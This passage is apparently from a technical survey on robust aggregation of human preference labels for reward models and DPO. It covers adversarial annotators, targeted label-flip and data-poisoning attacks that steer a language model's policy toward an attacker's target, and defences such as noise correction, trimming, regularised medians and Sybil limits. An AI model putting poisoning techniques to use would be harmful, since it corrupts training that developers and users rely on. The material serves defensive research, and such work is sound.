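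*Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) uses trusted answers to train a classifier when as many as 80 percent of workers are adversarial. Workers can label single examples or say which of two examples is more likely to be positive. Suppose 20 percent of workers are honest and each is wrong 1 percent of the time. Then at most about 80.2 percent of the pool can agree on a wrong answer, so an answer with a larger majority must be right. Otherwise, the developer asks the trusted source and drops everyone who was wrong, which removes at least about a fifth of the pool and hardly any honest workers.

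The number of trusted answers does not grow with the size of the dataset. However, Zeng and Shen require honest workers' error rate to be below one sixteenth of their share of the pool. If 20 percent of workers are honest, they must be right more than 98.75 percent of the time. People who compare two plausible chatbot answers disagree with each other, and with themselves, far more often than the remaining 1.25 percent. Zeng and Shen also require the trusted source to never be wrong, whereas Steinhardt and colleagues allow the manager's ratings to be noisy.

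### Dropping the Bradley–Terry model

All the ranking methods above assume that honest annotators follow one Bradley–Terry model. *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity* (Zhang and Chen, 2025) proposes an estimator called MASTER that drops this assumption. MASTER chooses the ranking that agrees with as many individual comparisons as possible, a rule voting theorists associate with John Kemeny. In the running example, A over B over C agrees with 230 of the 300 labels, and the next best ranking, B over A over C, agrees with 200.

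MASTER assumes that there is one true ranking and that every rater is more likely to choose the better item in every pair. Above 50 percent, the probability can vary freely between raters and pairs, so one rater may choose the better item 55 percent of the time and another 95 percent. The 35 in the running example violate this assumption because they always put A below B, so the proof does not apply to them. MASTER still returns a ranking in this case, which is the majority's.

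Differences in how often raters choose the better item can be enough to make other methods rank items incorrectly. Zhang and Chen simulated 100 items in two groups, the top 50 and the bottom 50. On average, raters chose the better item 80 percent of the time within a group and 70 percent of the time across groups. If every pair were compared once, the worst item in the top group would win about 45 of its 99 comparisons on average. The best item in the bottom group would win about 54, because every other item in its group is weaker. Borda therefore puts these two items in the wrong order even with unlimited data.

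On data that did not follow the Bradley–Terry model, with 10,000 raters who each compared one pair, Borda put 12.5 percent of pairs in the wrong order, a Bradley–Terry fit 8.7 percent and MASTER 1.7 percent. When the data did follow the model, MASTER got 6.5 percent of pairs wrong and the Bradley–Terry fit 3.8 percent. A developer who gives up the model can therefore expect moderately more errors if it was right and far fewer if it was badly wrong.

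MASTER also gives less weight to surprising wins. Zhang and Chen ranked professional tennis players by their match results from 2000 to 2018. The Bradley–Terry fit placed Andy Roddick fifth, which they attribute partly to his winning five of nine matches against Novak Djokovic, the top-ranked player. MASTER placed Roddick eleventh because it gives a win over Djokovic no more weight than any other win.

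Finding the best ranking is computationally hard, since n items have n! possible rankings. Zhang and Chen start from an approximate solution and rearrange three neighbouring items at a time. This search does not always find the best ranking, but their proof only requires one that agrees with the data at least as well as the true ranking. The search found such a ranking in more than 95 percent of their simulations.

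### Copeland and Borda under attack

Simpler rules also have guarantees against voters who answer arbitrarily. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* gives a lower bound on the share of votes an attacker must control to change the ranking at all. The bound holds if honest rankings cluster around a central one. As the number of items n grows, it shrinks as 1/n for Copeland and as 1/n^(3/2) for Borda, so Copeland seems to be the safer choice.

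But these are only guarantees, and the true thresholds can be much higher. The table compares them when all honest annotators agree, using the thresholds from the first section.

| Items | Copeland, guaranteed | Copeland, actual | Borda, guaranteed | Borda, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 50% | 9% | 33% |
| 10 | 3.7% | 50% | 1.8% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.36% | 50% | 0.06% | 1% |

Copeland's true threshold does not fall as items are added, because an attacker with a given share of the votes can move the result for any one pair by at most that share, however many items there are. The bound falls because it sums the attacker's possible effect over all pairs. Copeland's advantage over Borda is therefore larger than the two formulas suggest, at least when honest annotators mostly agree.

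The same paper's simulations are less clear-cut. With 15 items and 250 participants, the smallest share of attackers that changed the ranking was 1 percent for Borda and 4.7 percent for Copeland. With 500 participants, it was 15.7 percent for Borda and 8.3 percent for Copeland. One likely reason is that the simulated attackers submitted the true ranking in reverse. This is a weak attack on Borda because it puts neighbouring items only one place apart. If honest annotators are unanimous, reversal needs half the votes to succeed, while the saboteur's ranking described in the first section needs only 1/n.

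The paper also tests Kemeny's rule, which MASTER extends to incomplete rankings. In simulations with 8 items and 100 rankings, of which 30 were random, Kemeny put an average of 0.06 of the 28 pairs in the wrong order, Copeland 0.07 and Borda 0.25. Kemeny again made the fewest errors and Borda the most when the attackers submitted reversed rankings.

A quick repair brings rankings from other rules close to Kemeny's. The developer takes a finished ranking and swaps any two neighbours if a majority prefers the lower one, until no such pair remains. In the simulations, this closed nearly all of the gap between how well Borda and Kemeny fitted the votes. In the running example, the Bradley–Terry fit gives B, A, C. A majority prefers A to B, so a single swap produces A, B, C and overrules the 35.

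## Training a reward model or policy on labels that may be flipped

Without annotator identifiers, a developer cannot filter annotators or weight them by reliability, but can still change the training loss so that a limited number of wrong labels does little harm. Most such methods treat a wrong label as a flip, meaning that the dataset lists the wrong answer as the winner.

### What a flipped label does to training

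Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids the need for a reward model by expressing each answer's reward in terms of the policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the usual RLHF objective, which favours high reward but penalises the policy π for differing from a reference policy, π_ref. At the optimum, the reward of answer y to prompt x equals τ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where τ is the strength of the penalty (1/β in the earlier notation). The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so the prompt term cancels. The developer can therefore put this expression into the ordinary logistic loss and train the policy directly to predict the labels.

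Reward models and DPO use the same loss. Let h be the margin by which the model scores the labelled winner above the labelled loser. The loss for that label is ℓ(h) = log(1 + e^(−h)). Training on the label pushes h upward, with a gradient of magnitude σ(−h), which is the probability the model gives to the opposite choice. The gradient is 0.05 for a label the model predicts with 95 percent probability and 0.95 for one it predicts with 5 percent probability. Once a model has learned most preferences correctly, the flipped labels therefore have the largest gradients.

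### Correcting for random flips

Suppose a random process flips each label with the same probability ε, below one half, whatever the comparison. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, give a corrected loss L whose average over the flips equals the ordinary loss on the true label. It must satisfy two equations, one for each possible true label:

(1 − ε)L(h) + εL(−h) = ℓ(h)

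(1 − ε)L(−h) + εL(h) = ℓ(−h).

Multiplying the first by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, gives

L(h) = ((1 − ε)ℓ(h) − εℓ(−h)) / (1 − 2ε).

For example, suppose ε = 0.2 and the model scores the true winner 1 point higher than the loser. The ordinary loss on the true label is 0.313. The corrected loss is −0.020 if the label is intact and 1.647 if it is flipped. Its average is 0.8 × (−0.020) + 0.2 × 1.647 = 0.313.

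Since ℓ(−h) = ℓ(h) + h, the corrected loss simplifies to ℓ(h) − εh/(1 − 2ε). The second term adds a constant pull of ε/(1 − 2ε) toward every observed label, right or wrong. This works on average because the right labels outnumber the wrong ones.

If 70 percent of true labels favour x over y, flipping a fifth of all labels at random reduces that to 62 percent. Ordinary training learns 62 percent, while the corrected loss recovers (0.62 − 0.2)/0.6 = 70 percent, using the same formula as for annotators who vote the opposite way. An earlier heuristic, conservative DPO, mixes in a share ε of the loss for the opposite label. This may curb overfitting, but it moves the estimate further from the truth, from 62 to 57 percent, because it adds the opposite label's loss where the corrected loss subtracts it.

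Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the correction multiplies the number of labels needed by about 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor as for opposite voters. The proof covers policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, up to a normalising constant. It assumes that the reference policy's answers cover those features well and that the model's parameters are bounded. Without that bound, a flexible model given each comparison only once can lower the corrected loss without limit by widening every margin, including those on flipped labels, because the added pull does not weaken as margins grow.

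The developer must also know ε, the fraction of labels that are flipped. If 62 percent of labels favor one response, the true share could be 70 percent with a fifth of labels flipped, or 62 percent with none flipped. Correcting for flips that did not happen makes the model overconfident. For example, wrongly assuming that a fifth of labels were flipped turns a true share of 70 percent into 83 percent.

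The method works well when the flips are random. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, used a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and flipped 40 percent of the training labels. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for conservative DPO and 0.99 for the corrected version, which matched DPO trained on clean labels. When they trained a separate reward model instead, the correction raised the final policy's reward from 0.78 to 0.94.

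Later tests are less favourable. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30 percent of the labels in a safety dataset and found that the performance of conservative and corrected DPO declined more slowly than that of plain DPO, but still noticeably at the higher rates. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the flip rate vary between comparisons, which is more realistic because people make more mistakes on hard ones, but requires estimating more from the same labels.

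### Limiting or dropping surprising labels

Several methods from 2024 make no assumption about how the wrong labels arose, only about how many there are. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give each label i its own error term δᵢ, so that the probability of the observed choice becomes σ(hᵢ + δᵢ). A penalty of λ|δᵢ| keeps most of these terms at zero. For a given margin, the best error term is

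δᵢ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − hᵢ, 0).

Substituting this back shows that the method caps each label's pull at λ. With λ = 0.2, a label with a predicted probability of 90 percent still has a pull of 0.1, but one with a predicted probability of 5 percent has a pull of 0.2 instead of 0.95.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that the estimated rewards converge to the true ones if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the dataset. The result doesn't cover a minority that supplies a fixed share of the labels. The theorem also sets the penalty so high that λ equals 1 in the notation used here. Since no label can pull harder than 1, every error term is zero and the method is identical to ordinary training. The theorem therefore shows that a vanishing share of bad labels does little harm, but not that the cap helps. The experiments provide better evidence that it does. In them, the method beat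 standard RLHF on simulated robots under three kinds of labelling error, including a systematic one in which simulated annotators gave too much weight to the end of each clip.

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who can inspect a fixed dataset and arbitrarily change a share ε of it, both answers and labels. The method looks for the reward function that best explains some subset containing a share 1 − ε of the data. Searching every subset would take too long, so the algorithm alternates between fitting the rewards and dropping the labels that the current fit makes least likely. Where the data cover possible behaviour poorly, it also trains the policy against the least favourable reward function consistent with the estimate.

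The guarantee bounds how far the policy's reward falls short of the best, and more data cannot bring that bound to zero. With very good coverage, the bound shrinks almost in proportion to the contamination share ε. Under weaker conditions, it shrinks only as √ε or ε^(1/4). Cutting ε from 4 to 1 percent reduces the bound by a factor of about 2.8, 2 or 1.4 respectively.

A third approach cleans the data before training. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a table of the log-odds for every pair has a very regular structure, so isolated corrupted entries stand out. *CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) uses this structure to recover the original table. However, its proof holds only if at most about one in a thousand of any item's comparisons are corrupted, and a minority that dislikes one item affects all of that item's comparisons.

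### A budget of adversarial flips

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies an attacker who can flip any K labels, perhaps to steer the policy towards a chosen target. The developer knows an upper limit on K but not which labels the attacker flipped, and has no clean labels to check against.

Their defence relies on the fact that, in DPO with linear features, flipping a label changes its contribution to the gradient by a fixed vector, proportional to the difference between the two answers' features. The length of that vector measures how much damage a flip could do. It is the same whichever answer won, so the developer can compute it before training. Trim-K deletes the K comparisons with the longest vectors, whether or not their labels look wrong. Soft-Trim-K keeps them but gives them less weight.

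Let s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … be these lengths and N the number of comparisons. For every set of at most K flips, Yang and colleagues prove that the gradient under Trim-K differs from the gradient of DPO on clean data by at most

(Ks_(K+1) + s₁ + … + s_K)/N + Ks_(K+1)/(N − K).

The first term covers the information lost by deleting comparisons, and the second covers the flipped labels that remain. If training also stays within a bounded region, a similar bound limits how far the policy can drift throughout. But the same argument gives plain DPO a smaller gradient bound, (s₁ + … + s_K)/N, so this formula does not show that trimming is better than plain DPO. A sharper version replaces the first term with the information actually lost, which a developer cannot calculate without clean labels. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not rank the methods.

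Yang and colleagues flipped 48,000 of the 160,000 labels in a dataset of Reddit preferences, choosing which to flip in three ways: at random, by how much damage a flip could do, and to steer training towards a target policy. They measured how far each trained policy was from one trained with DPO on clean labels, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical policies. Some versions add a quadratic penalty that keeps the parameters close to the reference policy's. WDPO is an existing method designed for data that shift between training and use.

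| Training method | Random flips | Most damaging comparisons | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| WDPO | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

The noise correction works better than any other method against random flips, but it is by far the worst against targeted ones. At a flip rate of 30 percent, it adds a pull of 0.75 toward every label, including the flipped ones. Random flips mostly cancel out, but targeted flips all pull the model in the same direction, so the correction amplifies their effect.

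Trim-K does best in the second column because the attacker there flips exactly the comparisons that Trim-K deletes. When the flips were targeted, only 42 percent of them were among those comparisons, and Trim-K did worse than plain DPO. Adding the penalty helped much more, but it moves the policy 0.069 away from clean DPO even when no labels are flipped.

In another test on three datasets, the methods with a penalty produced policies further from the clean policy than plain DPO did when the attacker flipped 5 percent of labels, but closer when the attacker flipped 20 or 30 percent. At 20 percent, they stayed closer even when the developer misjudged K. Trimming contributed little on the Reddit data, where the penalty alone reduced the divergence from 0.074 to 0.039 and adding trimming with the best K reduced it only to 0.036.

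All of these policies were linear functions of 384 fixed features. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, and ordinary fine-tuning changes the features. The damage a flipped label can do then changes during training, and the guarantee no longer applies.

An attacker may also add comparisons instead of flipping existing ones. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, analyse how many added comparisons it takes to steer training to a chosen policy. In their upper bounds, the number that suffices grows with the size of the genuine dataset, so the attacker's share of the data matters more than the count. A target far from the reference policy generally takes more comparisons, and DPO then tends to be harder to attack than RLHF with a separate reward model. But when the genuine dataset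 is large, their lower bound for DPO no longer guarantees that the attacker needs any minimum number of comparisons.

### What happens to A and B

In the running example, we can describe the 35 as people who flip the majority's labels, but only on the two comparisons that involve A. B wins because they agree with the majority on the third. If they had flipped all three, every pair would have split 65 to 35 and ordinary training would have put A first.

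A correction for random flips cannot undo this. On A and B alone, assuming a 10 percent flip rate raises A's share from 65 to 69 percent, which strengthens the majority's answer even if the minority is sincere. When the model fits all three answers together, the correction preserves the Borda order but widens the gaps between scores, so B's lead grows. If the minority is malicious, that lead should shrink instead. The table shows what the other methods do with unlimited labels and an unconstrained score for each answer.

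| Training rule | First place | Lead over the other of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | B | 0.08 |
| Corrected for 10 percent random flips | B | 0.11 |
| Pull capped at 0.2 | A | 1.39 |
| Least likely labels dropped, best solution | A | Unlimited |
| Least likely labels dropped, alternating from the ordinary fit | B | 0.15 |

The cap changes the winner because the most surprising labels in the dataset, those that put C above A, also lower A's score the most. Dropping the 70 least likely labels, which matches the number of labels on which the minority dissents, can also put A first. The remaining 230 labels agree perfectly, so A's lead can grow without limit. However, the alternating algorithm may never find this solution. If it starts from the ordinary fit, which puts B slightly ahead of A, it drops the 35 labels for C over A and then 35 of the labels for A over B. Refitting widens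 B's lead, and the algorithm drops the same kinds of labels again.

Trim-K doesn't help here. When each answer has its own score, a flip on any of the three pairs could be equally harmful, so the choice of which comparisons to delete is arbitrary. A model whose flip rate varies between comparisons can fit the data exactly, with a rate of 35 percent on A's pairs and zero on the other pair. But requiring every rate to be below one half means assuming in advance that the majority is right.

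### When these methods are the right tool

The noise correction suits accidents unrelated to the content of the responses, such as misclicks or a bug that sometimes swaps the two responses. A developer can estimate an upper limit on the flip rate by asking annotators the same question twice. If annotators hold firm views and each answer has an independent 10 percent chance of being recorded wrongly, their two answers will differ 18 percent of the time. Annotators also sometimes change their minds, so if 18 percent of repeated answers differ, the flip rate is at most about 10 percent. Auditing the recording software would give a more direct estimate.

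Capping the influence of surprising labels, or dropping them, makes sense when someone may have tampered with a small part of a stored dataset and most comparisons have clear answers. A quadratic penalty is a reasonable precaution against a large attack, as long as the reference policy is already acceptable.

Before using the correction, the developer should collect extra labels on a few comparisons with obvious answers. If even 5 percent of labels in the running example had been flipped at random, there would have been less than a 1 percent chance that the labels unanimously favored B over C. The 35 percent dissent on A's comparisons must therefore have another cause, and no choice of ε will correct for it.

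## Limiting what one annotator can do to the result

Even when most annotators in a dataset are honest, many items may have no honest scores. If 100 honest annotators each score 30 random items out of 10,000, about 74 percent of the items get no score from them. An attacker who scores one of these items decides its result alone, because the average and median of a single score both equal that score. A developer who records who gave each label can prevent this by capping how far one person can move any result.

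### A median that starts from zero

*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) calls a rule L-Lipschitz resilient if removing everything one annotator reported never changes any item's result by more than L. The definition assumes nothing about the other annotators, so it still applies when most of them are attackers. A group of F attackers can change an item's result by at most F × L.

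The median does not meet this standard, even with many honest annotators. Suppose 50 people score an item 0 and 50 score it 1. Every number from 0 to 1 is then a median, and Allouah and colleagues choose the one nearest zero. One more score of 1 moves the median from 0 to 1, and the same would happen with a million people on each side.

Their alternative is the quadratically regularised median, the number z that minimises

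z²/(2L) + Σ |z − θₙ|,

where θₙ is annotator n's score and the sum covers only the people who scored the item. Without the squared term, this would be the ordinary median. The squared term pulls the result back towards zero, and pulls harder the further away it gets. Unless z coincides with somebody's score, setting the derivative to zero gives

z = L × (number of scores above z − number of scores below z).

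An extreme score therefore counts no more than a moderate one on the same side. Adding one annotator changes the difference in brackets by at most one, so the result moves by at most L. The table shows some results for L = 0.1.

| Scores for the item | Median | Regularised median |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker's score of 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Three honest scores of 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Twelve scores of 1, five of −1 | 1 | 0.7 |
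| Fifty-one scores of 1, fifty of 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The limit lowers the scores of good items that few people have seen. If three honest annotators give an item 1, seven more must agree before the result reaches 1. An item that five people score at 0.5 gets 0.5 and ranks above the item with only three scores of 1. This is acceptable on a platform that promotes items with high scores and removes items with low ones, because an item with little evidence should be neither promoted nor removed. It is a poor way to choose between two answers to a new prompt when there are only three labels.

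The choice of L can also change the winner when every item has many scores. Suppose the hundred annotators in the running example report their utilities from the honest reading as scores. With L = 0.1, the results are 1 for A, 0.8 for B and 0 for C, the same as the ordinary medians. With L = 0.02, A falls to 0.02 × (65 − 35) = 0.6, while B stays at 0.8 because all hundred annotators score it above zero, so B wins. But if the developer had first subtracted 0.5 from every score, A would have won at L = 0.02 too. A developer who wants strong resilience must therefore choose the zero point carefully.

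Resilience also limits only the influence of each individual annotator, so limiting a group's influence requires other rules. With L = 0.1, 35 coordinated attackers could move a result by up to 3.5, which is more than the whole range of scores in the example.

### Putting annotators on one scale

The regularised median treats a score of 0.8 as meaning the same thing whoever gives it. But some people score more harshly than others, and this is a bigger problem when they score different items. A natural remedy is to rescale each person's scores to run from 0 to 1.

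Allouah and colleagues give an example that shows why this fails. Four items have true values of −2, −1, 1 and 2. Some annotators score only the first three items and the others score only the last three, and everyone agrees on the true values. After stretching, the first group's scores are 0, 1/3 and 1, and the second group's are 0, 2/3 and 1. If the first group is larger, the third item's median score is 1, the same as the fourth's, although everyone thinks the fourth is better. They prove that no reasonable method can rule out such errors if it rescales each person's scores independently of everyone else's.

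Their own algorithm, Mehestan, compares annotators on the items they share:

1. Stretch each annotator's scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. For every two annotators who scored some of the same items, compare how far apart they placed those items. The average ratio is one annotator's vote on how much to stretch the other's scale. Combine the votes for each annotator.
3. Compare their adjusted scores on shared items in the same way, to decide how far to shift each annotator's scale up or down.
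4. Take the regularised median of the adjusted scores for each item.

In the example, both groups place the second and third items two thirds apart, so step 2 changes nothing. If the groups are the same size and large enough, step 3 moves the first group's scores down by one sixth and the second group's up by one sixth. The groups then agree on both shared items, and all four results have the right proportions.

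An attacker could also lie about the shared items to distort other people's scales. Steps 2 and 3 therefore clip each vote to a window around the regularised median of the votes before averaging. The window widens as more people vote, so with enough annotators it contains every honest vote and the result is the plain average. Allouah and colleagues run each step at the stricter setting L/7 to keep the whole algorithm within L.

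Mehestan also has a property they call sparse unanimity. If all annotators share the same underlying values and differ only in how they use the scale, the algorithm recovers those values exactly, up to a common stretch and shift. Every two annotators must have at least two items in common to which each gave different scores. A shared calibration set of the kind described earlier would usually ensure this. Each item also needs more than

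(8/L) × (largest difference in value / smallest difference in value)²

annotators. For the four items above and L = 0.1, that is 1,280 annotators per item, and for ten evenly spaced values it is 6,480. These numbers are sufficient but may not be necessary. Halving L doubles them.

Recovering a unanimous view is a modest goal when a minority really does differ. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no resilient rule can always recover the view of a majority, even when the majority's members are sufficiently active. In a close vote, a rule that always followed the majority would have to reverse its result when a single person changed sides, but a resilient rule can move each score only slightly in response. The regularised median fails to follow the majority in such cases, as in the running example at L = 0.02, where it overrules 65 percent of the annotators.

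In simulations with 150 annotators and 300 items, Mehestan recovered the true values well when annotators had scored enough items. When scores were very sparse, it did worse than stretching each person's scale and taking medians, probably because too few annotators had scored the same items. Setting L to 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when everyone was honest and helped considerably against attackers. The attackers scored every item, all using the same set of random scores, while honest annotators scored about 8 percent of the items. If a tenth of the annotators were attackers, an average item would have 15 malicious scores and about 11 honest ones.

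### From comparisons to people, and from people to accounts

Preference labels are comparisons, so a developer has to turn them into scores before using any of these methods. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023) shows that changing one comparison has a bounded effect on the fitted scores if annotators express their preferences on a bounded scale. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) proves a similar bound for data that combine comparisons and ratings, and notes that stronger regularisation gives more resilience but a poorer fit.

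These bounds apply to each label, so if a developer pools everyone's labels in one fit, the bound for someone who supplies a thousand labels is a thousand times the bound for someone who supplies one. Fitting separate scores for each annotator and then combining those scores avoids this. Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos on a scale from −10 to 10, works this way. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes its design.

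Most Tournesol users compare too few videos for Mehestan's guarantees to hold, and the full algorithm was too slow for the site's small server. Hoang and colleagues therefore choose the 100 most active users who are sufficiently trusted and match everyone else's scale to theirs. They also estimate how uncertain each person's scores are, so that someone who has made only a few comparisons has less effect.

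An open website must also deal with people who create many accounts. Tournesol gives full trust to users with an email address from an organisation that controls who gets one, such as the World Health Organization, and these users can vouch for others. A fully trusted user who vouches for a thousand fake accounts adds at most four full votes' worth of trust in total, even if the fake accounts vouch for one another.

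Untrusted accounts still get a small vote. On each video, the extra voting power they receive cannot exceed two full votes plus a tenth of the trusted users' combined votes. If a thousand fake accounts target a video that no trusted user has rated, they share two votes, which would move the regularised median by at most 0.2 with L = 0.1. A company that hires its annotators can check their identities instead, but a public leaderboard has the same problem with fake accounts as Tournesol.

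### Annotators who lie to get the result they want

Capping an annotator's influence limits how much they can change the result by misreporting, but they may still benefit from doing it. Honest people then have a reason to exaggerate, as in the earlier case where 35 annotators rank A last to help B. A rule is strategyproof if no annotator can get an outcome they like better by misreporting.

When scores are single numbers, the median is strategyproof if each annotator wants the result to be as close as possible to their true score. Suppose the median is 0.4 and an annotator's true score is 0.9. Any report above 0.4 leaves the median unchanged, and a report below 0.4 can only move it further from 0.9.

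The regularised median has the same property, because it is the ordinary median of the real scores and some fixed dummy scores. With three annotators and L = 0.1, the dummy scores are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. Together with three real scores of 1, they give a median of 0.3, as in the table. Hervé Moulin's 1980 work on voting covers medians of this kind. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether Mehestan as a whole has the property, since each annotator's scores also affect other people's scales.

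Choosing among several answers is harder. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who care about the final policy. Utility is again a weighted sum of an answer's features, and the developer wants to maximise average utility.

They show that an annotator can gain by lying under an existing method, which maximises the sum of the estimated rewards. Suppose one annotator values only the first of two features and another values only the second. One answer has half a unit of each feature, and a rival answer has 0.75 of the first and none of the second. If both annotators are truthful, the balanced answer wins by 1 to 0.75. If the first annotator pretends to dislike the second feature, the rival wins by 0.75 to 0.5, and that annotator's utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which is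 designed to help whoever does worst.

One annotator who lies can eliminate nearly all of the total utility. For example, 99 honest annotators might each get 1/99 of a unit of utility from one answer and nothing from a second, while the hundredth annotator gets 0.01 from the second and nothing from the first. The second answer also has a large amount of a feature that nobody cares about. If the hundredth annotator claims to value that feature as strongly as the method allows, the second answer wins narrowly, and total utility falls from 1 to 0.01.

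This example depends on differences in how strongly people care. The honest annotators care so little that one person's maximum claim outweighs all 99 of them. If the developer first put every annotator's reward on the same scale, a single liar could not do this, but the developer would also lose real information about who cares most.

### Why strategyproof rules can be k times worse

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every strategyproof method with k annotators achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility (1 percent for a hundred annotators), however many labels it has.

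The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which states that any deterministic, strategyproof voting rule under which at least three candidates can win is a dictatorship, meaning that the same voter always gets their favourite. Kleine Buening and colleagues turn any election into a training problem with one answer per candidate. Each voter's favourite is worth 1 to them, their second choice almost 1, and the others almost nothing. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule.

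So the method must either follow one annotator or choose between only two answers. If it follows one annotator, that person's favourite may be everyone else's last choice, and their second choice may be everyone else's favourite. The method then picks an answer with average utility of about 1/k when another answer offers almost 1. If it chooses between only two answers, everyone may find both of them nearly worthless.

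Choosing at random does not avoid the problem. Allan Gibbard later proved that a strategyproof random rule must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules that consider only two candidates. Suppose every annotator has a different favourite that is worthless to the others, and they all share a second choice worth almost 1 to each. A randomly chosen dictator picks their favourite, so average utility is again about 1/k.

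Real preferences are rarely this awkward. In the running example, a randomly chosen dictator picks A 65 percent of the time and B 35 percent, and no annotator has a reason to lie. If the labels are honest, average utility is 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.87, or about 0.73, which is 84 percent of what B would give.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that random dictatorship is strategyproof when utilities are linear in known features. They prove the same for holding a separate vote on each question the deployed system will face, if each question has two possible answers. Each vote then affects only its own question, so an annotator gains nothing by misreporting a preference. When the system must choose among three answers to the same prompt, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite problem returns. Nobody has yet explicitly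 described all the strategyproof methods.

### A median of estimated rewards

Kleine Buening and colleagues also propose a method that is approximately strategyproof under an extra assumption. They call it Pessimistic Median of MLEs, after the maximum-likelihood estimates it starts from:

1. Estimate each annotator's feature weights from that person's own labels.
2. Draw a confidence region around each estimate, which shrinks as the annotator supplies more labels.
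3. Pick one set of weights from each region and take the median weight for each feature. Repeat for every possible selection to get the full set of plausible medians.
4. For each policy, find the lowest average reward it could have under any of these medians. Choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

Let d be the number of features, n the number of labels per annotator, and δ a small chance that the guarantees fail. The most an annotator can gain by lying is then a constant times

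κ√((d + log(k/δ))/n).

Here κ is larger when the annotator's comparisons are less informative about the policies the method could choose. Standard guarantees depend only on how well the data cover the best policy, but this one depends on how well they cover every policy, because an annotator who lies could steer the method towards any of them.

If everyone is truthful, average utility falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

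√(d log(k/δ)/k) + kκ*√((d + log(k/δ))/n),

where κ* measures how well the data cover the best policy. The part with n in it grows with the number of annotators, so doubling k means collecting four times as many labels from each person to keep that part the same. With 100 annotators, ten features and κ* = 1, reducing it to 0.1 would take about ten million labels each, ignoring constants and logarithms. The factor of k may come from the method of proof. Moving every number in a list by at most some amount moves the median by at most that amount, however long the list is.

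All of this assumes that the average features a policy can produce form a box, so that a policy can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. The best policy then maximises every feature with a positive median weight and minimises every feature with a negative one. In effect, annotators vote separately on whether to have more or less of each feature, which is how the method avoids the impossibility result.

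Few real problems have this structure. A more detailed answer is usually longer, and a policy that chooses A more often must choose B or C less often. Suppose three annotators value A, B and C at (1, 0.5, 0), (0.6, 1, 0) and (0, 0.3, 1). The medians are 0.6, 0.5 and 0, so A wins. If the second annotator reports 0 for A instead of 0.6, A's median drops to 0 and that annotator's favourite, B, wins.

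The bound on lost utility also requires the median of many annotators' weights to be close to their average, which the proof assumes but the theorem does not state. This is true if the weights are spread evenly around the average, but not if a minority differs strongly in one direction. Suppose 65 percent of annotators give a feature a weight of 0.1 and 35 percent give it −1. The median is 0.1 however many annotators there are, but the average is −0.285, so the method would promote a feature that lowers average utility. That is the right result if the 35 percent are malicious, but if they are honest, the method fails to maximise average utility when a minority has the most to lose.

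### Weighting people truthfully when the answer comes out later

Sometimes a developer eventually learns which answer was right. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, consider drivers who tell a navigation app whether a road is congested, which sensor data later confirm. Each driver reports a probability. The app trains a language model on the weighted average of the reports and, once it has the sensor data, updates the weights:

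new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error).

The drivers want as much weight as possible over time, because weight brings pay or influence. If a driver thinks there is a 70 percent chance of congestion, reporting 0.7 gives an expected squared error of 0.21. Any other report adds the square of its difference from 0.7, so reporting 0.8 gives 0.22. Because the weight falls in proportion to the error, a driver maximizes expected weight by reporting their true belief. Roughgarden and Schrijvers studied weight updates with this property in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (2017), and *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) explains that linear updates have it but many standard updates do not.

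Hedge, a standard algorithm, multiplies each weight by e^(−η × error) instead. This curve rewards risk, so with η = 1, the driver who believes 70 percent does best by reporting about 81 percent. However, η is normally small in long runs. At the value Hao and Duan use for five workers and 500 rounds, about 0.05, the best report is less than half a percentage point from the worker's true belief. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) describes a similar earlier result that, under an equivalent algorithm, experts never benefit from misreporting by more than about 1/√T over T rounds. Hao and Duan report that in their simulations Hedge's average regret did not shrink over time, which is hard to explain if workers exaggerate only as much as it benefits them.

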